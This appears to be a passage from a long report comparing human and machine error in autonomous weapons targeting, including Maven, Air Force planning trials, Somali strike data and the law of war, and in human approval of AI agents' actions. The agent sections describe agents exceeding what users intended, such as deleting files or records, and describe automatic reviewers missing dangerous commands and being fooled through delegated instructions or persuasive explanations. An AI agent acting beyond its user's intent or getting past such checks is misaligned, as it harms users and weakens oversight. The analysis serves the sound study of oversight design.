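- It need not distort new information to fit what it already expects, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

Arkin claimed that robots might do better than people, whose record he considered poor, but not that they would be perfect. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

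He also designed what he called an ethical governor, a program that checks proposed attacks against the laws of war and the mission's rules and blocks any that would break them. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from attacking a group of fighters because they were in a cemetery.

The self-protection argument is good, but it supports removing the soldier from danger more than it supports autonomy. A person controlling a robot from a safe place doesn't need to shoot first either. Better sensors can also help a human if the software displays what they detect.

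The argument that machines lack emotion gives better support to the claim that they would commit fewer atrocities than to the claim that they would make fewer mistakes. The Army survey covered abuse and attitudes, and did not measure how often troops misidentified people. Fear can also affect a machine indirectly, because people choose its settings. A commander who expects an attack may lower the confidence the machine needs before it fires, and it will then raise more false alarms.

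### Context, surrender and civilian status

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, rejected Arkin's optimism in papers including *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He argued that robots could use sensors to detect humans, but could not reliably distinguish fighters from civilians, particularly when the fighters wore no uniforms, or recognise people who were wounded or surrendering.

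Sharkey's deeper objection was that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian. The law of war defines civilians largely as people who are not members of armed forces, and they lose their protection while they take part directly in the fighting. To apply these rules, a soldier has to understand what people are doing and why. A robot that lacks this understanding will not gain it from better cameras. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is even harder, because there is no agreed way to weigh lives against military advantage.

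Human Rights Watch added in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotion also restrains people. A soldier may pity someone the rules would allow him to kill, or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A robot would lack mercy as well as anger, and would carry out an unlawful order if its program allowed it to.

Arkin accepted much of this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could meet a high standard, but opposed a permanent ban. He wanted them used alongside soldiers on narrow missions, such as countering snipers or clearing buildings, where there might be few civilians. He said the robot should hold fire when uncertain, so it would not need to resolve every difficult case.

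A machine programmed to hold fire when its confidence is low can still mistake a tractor for a launcher with high confidence and attack it. The ethical governor has a similar limitation, because it can apply a rule about cemeteries only if its map shows the cemetery. The dispute is largely about whether engineers can build a machine that detects when it cannot interpret a scene reliably. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2012, which weakens Sharkey's point about sensors but does less to answer his point about context.

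Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger officer, makes a version of Sharkey's argument in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He describes a child crouching by a road who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and argues that more data won't let a machine make this judgement in close combat on the ground. However, he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in controlled airspace, where there is less to confuse them. This is fairly close to Arkin's position that robots should begin with narrow missions, but one of Arkin's examples is clearing buildings, which is the kind of close combat Ramos would exclude.

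The harm from an error also depends on where it happens. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, says she was told that a weapon that misses its target hits water at sea but civilians in a city.

### How accurate have Maven and human analysts been?

The most widely quoted comparison comes from tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg reported on in early 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and the AI system Maven about 60% of the time. Maven did worse outside deserts because its training images came mostly from deserts.

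People were clearly better on these figures. But the summary doesn't report false alarms and misses separately, or whether the analysts had more time than the machine. The invented table above shows how a machine that finds 60% of targets can still cause less harm than an analyst who finds 84%, a possibility that is hidden when only the share of correct identifications is reported.

Earlier accuracy figures for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that the software was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. In Somalia, more than half of its early detections were wrong, Kraus reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the book also says the first models were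 less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%.

Different conditions probably explain some of this range, and different measures may explain more. For example, one could truthfully say both that the search drones' detector is 90% accurate and that half of its flags are wrong.

Maven also had trouble when the war changed what its targets looked like. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In 2021–22, developers reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

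All of these figures are now out of date. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes a system that has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023–24, and asserts that it can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. The paper gives evidence for the speed, but no error rates to support the claim about rigour. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, Whitworth's agency has created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one from its own Maven program and one from another intelligence organisation. It would be wrong to quote 60% as Maven's accuracy today, but there seems to be no newer public figure.

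### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more recent comparisons from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first three took place in Las Vegas in 2025. Software companies had about two weeks to build tools that helped military staff plan operations.

In the second experiment, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The U.S. Department of War reported that its accuracy was on par with theirs. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Only 70% of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. At 70%, somebody would have to find the roughly 90 invalid options in every 300.

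Robert Claude, a US Space Force general involved in the programme, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather (Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*). He expected later tools to make fewer errors, but thought people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his measured view with the enthusiasm of the official press release.

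According to DVIDS's official account, *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, people in the third experiment took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best system reached 97%.

This compares the best machine with typical people. Seven teams brought tools, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports only that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. If the Air Force chose the best of several systems after seeing the scores, some of that system's lead may have been luck. In a fairer test, the Air Force would choose the system first and then give it new problems. But the gap between 48% and 97% is so large that luck is unlikely to explain all of it, and the software may well be better at this kind of planning.

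But the task was planning, not identifying targets. A plan had to combine things such as routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft, which software can calculate quickly. All of these can be correct even if the target is a school. The results are therefore very weak evidence about whether humans or machines would make fewer targeting errors.

Reports on later experiments have mostly focused on results other than targeting errors. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes faster decisions, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the workload of mixed Air Force and Space Force crews. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together would outperform either alone, but the pooled experiments discussed earlier found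 that they usually do not.

### The human record

Larry Lewis of CNA, a US research organisation that works closely with the military, has studied civilian casualties and friendly fire in American operations. His report *Redefining Human Control* (2018) treats misidentification as a major cause of both. In other cases, the attackers hit their intended target but did not know civilians were nearby. Lewis argues that a person at the moment of firing often cannot correct earlier errors, so human control has to cover the whole process of finding and choosing a target.

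The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 resulted from human error. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and many Afghans at the city's airport. Expecting another attack, US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They interpreted the driver's ordinary stops as suspicious and the water containers he loaded as explosives. The strike killed the driver, who was an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, including seven children. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

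A member of the Maven team later claimed that all ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone cameras, as Kraus recounts. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a detector would have labelled the car as a car and the driver as a person, which the analysts already knew. They misjudged what he was doing. But the review also found that a child was visible, though easy to miss, in the video about two minutes before the strike. Software that searched every frame for children might have detected the child and warned the crew. Lewis and his colleague Andrew Ilachinski proposed uses of this kind in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022).

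Ramos made his own mistake in August 2009, after his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have prevented this by flagging contradictions in the information, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

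His account is good evidence that well-trained people with plenty of support make serious errors. He bases his conclusion that machines shouldn't decide on his argument about judgement, not on what happened that day. Another Maven team member drew the opposite conclusion from a friendly-fire incident in 2011. He told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Patriot shootings in 2003 refute his general claim.

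Like the earlier combat cases, these incidents don't show how often people make mistakes. People have also made nearly all the decisions to attack, so they have made nearly all the known mistakes.

### Did Maven reduce civilian harm in Somalia?

Somalia offers a rough comparison of attacks before and after the arrival of AI. The US military introduced Maven at an airbase there in December 2017, and Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm, has records of American strikes in the country from before and after that date. Shabibi compared the two years on either side in an article that The Intercept and Airwars published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures, to which the last row adds a simple division:

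| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He did not claim that Maven caused the increase, and he listed other changes that happened at about the same time.

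Much of the increase came from more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

That part of the increase could be due to chance. Harmful strikes rose from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference in rates at least this large between the two periods would occur about a quarter of the time. Deaths vary even more than harmful strikes, because a single attack on a crowded house can kill many people.

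The rules had also changed in early 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let less senior officers approve strikes. Either change could increase the harm per strike as well as the number of strikes.

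The timing supports this explanation, because the surge in strikes began months before Maven arrived and the rate barely changed when it did. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) reports Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation (about 3.8 a month), more than in the previous five years combined. In 2018, the first full year with Maven, there were 47 (3.9 a month). The rate rose to 12 a month in early 2019, which might reflect growing use of Maven or something else.

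The "before" period also combines more than a year under the strict rules with about eight months under the looser ones. Comparing only those eight months with 2018 would separate the effect of Maven from the effect of the rules somewhat better, but it would leave even fewer strikes to analyse.

It's also unclear how much the military used Maven. Manson told Hendrix that the software examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using it. They returned to it after a specialist came to help, and it later detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. The system was therefore present but disconnected for some of the "after" period. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of Shabibi's article on Airwars' website, notes that information about which strikes used Maven remains classified.

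The casualty figures are disputed too. Airwars built its records from local Somali media, social media, photographs and video, and located each reported strike. After a nine-month review, it counted up to 280 non-combatants allegedly killed in American actions since 2007. The US military's Africa Command had acknowledged two, as The Intercept (2020) reported. The command argued that the armed group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and pressured people into false claims, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Shabibi's use of minimum figures reduces the risk of exaggeration, but better local reporting over time could still make later strikes look more harmful.

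A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but there were too few strikes in Somalia even for that. Researchers would need about 200 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in the share of strikes that cause harm. The analysis could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, it shows that the advocates' claim of fewer civilian deaths lacks support in one of the first places where the US military used the system.

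### Errors that happen together

An average error rate leaves out whether errors happen one at a time. Suppose 100 drones each make one attack a day. In one fleet, every drone has an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. In the other, there is a 1% chance each day that a common fault, such as a bad software update, makes all of them do so. Both fleets average one wrong attack a day:

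| Wrong attacks in a day | Independent errors | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99% |
| Five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| All 100 | Practically impossible | 1% |

A hundred wrong attacks at once may be much worse than a hundred spread over several months. Simultaneous attacks could destroy a whole friendly unit or convince another country that a war has begun, and nobody would have time to learn from one mistake before the next.

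Common faults are also easy to miss in a test. After 30 days, the fleet with independent errors will have made about 30 wrong attacks. The fleet with the common fault has a 74% chance of having made none, so testers could report 3,000 attacks without an error, even though the fault had only 30 chances to appear. If snow triggers the fault, no number of test flights over a desert will reveal it.

People's errors are usually more independent than machines' because people differ in experience and attention, but people can also make the same mistake. Bad intelligence can mislead every analyst who reads it, and Ramos's snipers and machine gunners were not judging independently if they all expected the enemy in the same place.

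If 100 drones use the same detector, one fault can cause 100 wrong attacks. A designer can reduce this danger by using different detectors in different drones, or by having the drones attack one at a time. If somebody examined each result before the next attack, the fault would cause only one wrong attack. This requires finding out quickly that the attack was wrong, which a drone team often can't do. Machines have an advantage once somebody finds a fault, because one update can correct the whole fleet, while retraining 100 operators takes longer and helps some more than others.

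### Who may decide to kill?

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer errors than humans. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that whether machines should be allowed to decide whom to kill would still be an open question even if they were shown to save lives on average. He thought a decision to kill should involve a person who understands what it means to take a life. In his view, killing by machine calculation treats the victim as an object and so violates human dignity.

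The main reply is that civilians are owed the method that harms the fewest of them. Arkin wrote in 2013 that if autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths, using them might become a moral requirement. Suppose human decisions would kill ten civilians in a campaign and machine decisions would kill eight. Anyone who insists on human decisions has to justify two more deaths, and the families of the dead may not care much whether a human or a machine made the mistake.

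Human decisions also often lack the reflection that Heyns valued. An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name, or clicks "accept" without knowing why the software flagged an object, has hardly considered the life at stake. If an operator mistakes a farmer's tractor for an empty launcher, no one considers the farmer at all. Heyns's objection seems strongest when the attacker knows that the target is a person, and weaker when the harm comes from misidentifying an object. It barely applies when the target is an incoming missile.

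Someone who objects to replacing the human check can answer that a human might at least have hesitated, and that a careless check is a reason to improve it. That answer is stronger if improving the check would save as many lives as replacing it. If it would save fewer, the disagreement is moral, and more measurements won't settle it.

A commander can often avoid choosing between human and machine judgment by letting software block attacks but not approve them. The careful drone operator approves 81 attacks on targets and 18 on other objects each hour. Suppose a second program, using maps and other evidence that the detector lacks, blocks half of the wrong attacks and one in 20 of the right ones. The drones would then attack about 77 targets and nine other objects, all of them approved by a person.

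## How do people approve the actions of software agents?

Language-model agents that write code, use web browsers or run business tasks create much the same problem as the search drones. One agent can take hundreds of small actions in an hour, far more than its user can check carefully. The user can undo most of them, but not all. An agent might delete a customer database that has no backup, or publish a confidential file.

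### Ways of asking permission

| Method | What the user decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | Whether this action may go ahead | The user stops reading the prompts |
| A list of allowed actions | Which actions never need a prompt | An allowed action does harm in a new situation |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the proposed steps are right | The agent carries out a sensible step badly |
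| Rules by risk | Which kinds of action need approval | A harmful action falls into a "safe" category |
| An automatic reviewer | Only what the reviewer or the agent passes on | The reviewer lets a harmful action through |

Many products combine approval methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, that let users approve an action once or grant a broader permission for the session or longer. A broad permission saves time but may not suit a later situation. Michael and Roesner identified this problem when they reviewed 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

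*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines plan approval with risk-based rules for individual actions. The agent first drafts a list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept. Developers also label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or complete a purchase, so another language model decides whether to ask the user.

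Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Read-only actions go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. Most other actions go to a separate model, which checks whether the user authorised them. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

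When the reviewer doubts an action, it blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way. The agent may then ask the user directly, but the software brings in the user automatically only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### Which actions are worth checking?

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, and its user needs 10 seconds to judge each one. Approving them all takes 33 minutes, while approving a selected 5%, or ten actions, takes 100 seconds. Suppose also that each action has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and that the user catches every error among the actions reviewed:

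| What the user reviews | Time | Chance that at least one error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 87% |
| Ten actions chosen at random | 100 seconds | 85% |
| Ten actions, chosen so well that they include half of all errors on average | 100 seconds | 63% |
| Ten actions, chosen so well that they include 90% of all errors on average | 100 seconds | 18% |
| All 200 actions | 33 minutes | 0% |

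Which 5% of the actions the user reviews matters more than the exact percentage. To reduce the risk to 18% with random checks, the user would have to review about 180 of the 200 actions, which takes half an hour. A user willing to spend the full 33 minutes could instead review ten well-chosen actions for more than three minutes each.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that takes "archive" to mean "delete" may repeat that mistake in dozens of actions, and one question about the plan could prevent all of those errors.

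Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so irreversible actions are an obvious choice for review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-action task would include one or two irreversible actions. But this is an average across very different agents, and an agent that handles customer emails would take many more.

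For reversible actions, an agent's uncertainty is an incomplete guide to when it should ask the user. An agent may be unsure which of two equally good hotels to book, though the user's answer would make little difference, or it may be confident in a wrong guess about the budget. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the error to avoid as acting alone when help would have improved the result. The paper proves that, for a given limit on such errors, an agent makes the fewest requests by asking whenever the chance that help would improve the result is above a threshold.

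The agent has to estimate that chance, so the method also asks for help at random in some cases below the threshold, much like the random audits described earlier. The tests covered medical diagnosis, household planning, maths and questions about tables. The method asked for help far less often than the same model did when deciding for itself, and missed useful help at a similar or lower rate. In some of these tests the help came from software tools, so the results are better evidence about choosing when to ask than about human approval.

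### What users do with permission prompts

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and reports on its own customers. Independent researchers have not verified them.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the figure in August was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since a perfect reviewer in the 200-action example would approve 99% of actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but plans may also be wrong more often or depend more on taste.

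Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. About half had written their own rules for allowing commands. Many of these rules allowed almost anything, for example by letting the agent run any Python program.

Anthropic's study from February found that users' habits changed with experience:

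| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary, which is a move from confirmation towards a veto. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Not every interruption is a safety check. In about a third of cases, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how closely users watched the nine in ten stretches of work they didn't interrupt.

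Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in only 11% to get approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. In the earlier tests, the threshold for asking varied widely between models, which is another reason to doubt that agents stop when they should.

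Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by agents that other companies built. It treats this as an upper limit because the model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The estimate was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often prompts prevent harm.

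According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

### Can an automatic reviewer do better?

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that bears on this hypothesis. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command did no actual harm. The automatic reviewer then judged the same commands:

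| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the reviewer caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the hypothesis, although testers who got through that many prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

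A human check after the reviewer would have added little. Testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

If these detection rates applied to the 200-action task, a user who spent 33 minutes reviewing every action would have an 82% chance of letting an error through. With the automatic reviewer, the chance would be 20%. But the rates may not apply to ordinary errors, such as a wrong price on a web page, because they don't look like dangerous commands.

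The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, and the company that sells the reviewer paid for the study. The result is good evidence that people click through prompts under these conditions, but weaker evidence that an engineer would do so when changing her employer's live database.

The reviewer did somewhat worse in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In the same test, it needlessly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

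Anthropic acknowledged that the reviewer might be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Its August article compares real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. A model graded the harm, and users had mostly chosen their own settings, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

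Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that an automatic reviewer is better than constant prompts but notes that this one still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, and plans to work on ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access would also reduce the number of approval requests, since an agent that can't reach the customer database wouldn't need to ask before deleting it.

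### Testing interfaces

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with a language model simulating the user. The system completed 30.3% of 162 research and web tasks alone, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, which Mozannar and colleagues present as evidence that even light human involvement can help a lot.

The simulated user was involved in more than 10% of the tasks. That share is about 16 tasks, but the system completed about 35 more than it did alone. The user also commented on the system's plans and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the system had none. The test doesn't show how much each contribution helped, and a real person might give worse advice or take an hour to reply.

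Twelve people then used the prototype for an hour, running three tasks at once. They gave it an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100, though only 41.7% wanted to use such a system frequently. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Participants generally wanted to approve riskier actions such as payments. Three found it excessive to approve a revised plan when they had requested the change themselves.

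Four people wanted a third choice besides yes and no, which would let a user correct an order for the wrong pizza without rejecting the whole step. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, and two wanted it to group several questions into one interruption. It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask about budget and preferences at the start, and save later prompts for decisions such as payment.

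The study measured what people liked, not how many errors they caught, and what people like may not help them catch errors. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result. Some participants also found it hard to work out what an agent had done while they were doing another task.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting, match permissions to risk, and provide ways to undo mistakes. Undoing is particularly useful because the user doesn't have to catch every error in advance. These are proposals for future studies to test.

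### When several agents work together

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coordinating agent to remove old customer records and email the remaining customers. One agent decides that "old" means no order in the past year, and doesn't ask because the choice seems minor. Another agent deletes 4,000 records based on the resulting list, without checking it. A third then asks the owner to approve the email. By then, the owner can't prevent the deletion, and the approval prompt doesn't show how the first agent defined "old".

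Each agent may have had permission for its own step. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that even a single agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. With more agents, a wrong assumption also becomes more likely. If three agents each make one choice without asking, and each choice has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 14%.

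Delegation can also make an instruction written by an agent look like the user's. In Claude Code, when one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's request would normally be. A reviewer that checked only the second agent would treat the task as authorised. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the instruction at the time of delegation, when it can still compare it with what the user wrote. It also checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent, but at that point it can only attach a warning. Anthropic gives no separate accuracy figures for these two checks.

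A coordinating agent may also leave out information the user needs when it summarises another agent's request. Suppose the deleting agent warns that 300 of the 4,000 customers have unpaid invoices and that there is no backup. If the coordinator shortens this to "Remove old records?", the owner may approve a deletion they would have rejected after reading the full warning.

It would be better for ordinary software to calculate the action's effects and list them in the prompt: 4,000 deletions, 300 unpaid invoices, no backup. The original command wouldn't help an owner who can't read code. The agent's own explanation could come after the list. Anthropic's reviewer never sees the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve a harmful action, and a person could be persuaded in the same way.

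### Asking a stronger model before a person

An unsure agent can first consult a more capable, more expensive model, and ask a person only if that doesn't settle the matter. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses the handover from a weaker model to a stronger one. No human takes part, so the paper is only indirect evidence about when to involve a person.

In Shaikh's design, the weaker model keeps estimating its chance of success while it writes an answer. When it finishes, it decides whether to hand the task to the stronger model by using the rule for a fallible operator, with the stronger model as the operator. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and a handover is 15% as bad as a wrong answer, the weaker model should hand over the task when its estimated chance of being right is below 75%. Before it finishes, it must also weigh the downside of continuing against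 the chance that a few more words will make its estimate clearer.

Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at every step, though the threshold may rise or fall between steps. The proof assumes that signs of confidence are independent of one another, given whether the answer will be right or wrong, which he acknowledges is false for real text. In his simulation, making 30% of the weaker model's failures look like successes reduced overall accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because these confident mistakes gave no sign that the model needed help.

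The only test with real models used 257 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the smaller model handed 37% of the tasks to the larger one, on average less than a third of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated about as much text as the smaller model did alone. Waiting for the smaller model to finish before choosing which tasks to hand over gave about the same accuracy but required over 40% more text.

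The saving in money or computing power may be smaller, because Shaikh counted a word from the larger model as equal to a word from the smaller one, which is much cheaper to run. The results supported his predictions that handing over partway through is more efficient and that the model's estimate improves as it writes. He did not use real models to test his third prediction, that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse. He also didn't test the full policy with a changing threshold, and the experiment used only one pair of models and one set of tasks.

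A stronger model would reduce the number of questions that reach a person, but those that remain may be difficult. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed. If the smaller model had handed exactly those 97 tasks to the larger one, 43 of the answers (44%) would still have been wrong, and someone would have had to find them.

Answering some questions requires information rather than ability. In the Magentic-UI test, a simulated user running on a stronger model raised the completion rate to 42.6%, while one running on the same model as the agents but given the human-written plan raised it to 51.9%. A stronger model might write a better program for deleting old customer records, but only the shop's owner can say which customers count as old and whether the agents may delete their records.

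## What do laws and military policies require?

The owner of the online shop can choose which of her agents' actions need her approval, but an officer in charge of the search drones has less freedom because laws and military policies govern attacks. Most of the main military rules let a person set limits in advance, though they differ on how strict those limits must be. None of them requires a person to approve every target in all circumstances.

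### The law of armed conflict

The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, although the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The protocol does not mention autonomous weapons, but its rules apply to them as to any other weapon.

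Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military targets. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military target. If the drones attacked everything they flagged in their original search area, half of the attacks would hit things such as tractors and ambulances. A commander who knew this would struggle to argue that the attacks complied with Article 48.

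Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Even if a drone correctly identifies a rocket launcher, attacking it could be unlawful if it is parked beside a full school. Whether an attack is proportionate can also change within minutes, as people arrive or the launcher runs out of rockets.

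Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. The UN mission found that the United States had failed to meet this duty at Minab.

Whether the law requires human confirmation may depend on whether confirmation is "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. If the drone operator has time to review every flag and would stop 72 of the 90 wrong attacks, a commander who skips the review has probably not done everything feasible. A ship's crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile may not have time for a review, so on this reading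 the same law could require confirmation for the drone but not for the ship.

Some states and humanitarian organisations want more than this. They point out that the protocol assigns its duties to people, and that an officer who switches on a weapon in the morning can't weigh the harm to civilians who arrive at noon. A commander also can't call off an attack without knowing it is about to happen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, has warned that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

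According to the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not weapons, so the weapon itself doesn't have to judge what is lawful. A commander can make that judgement when deciding where, when and against what to use it.

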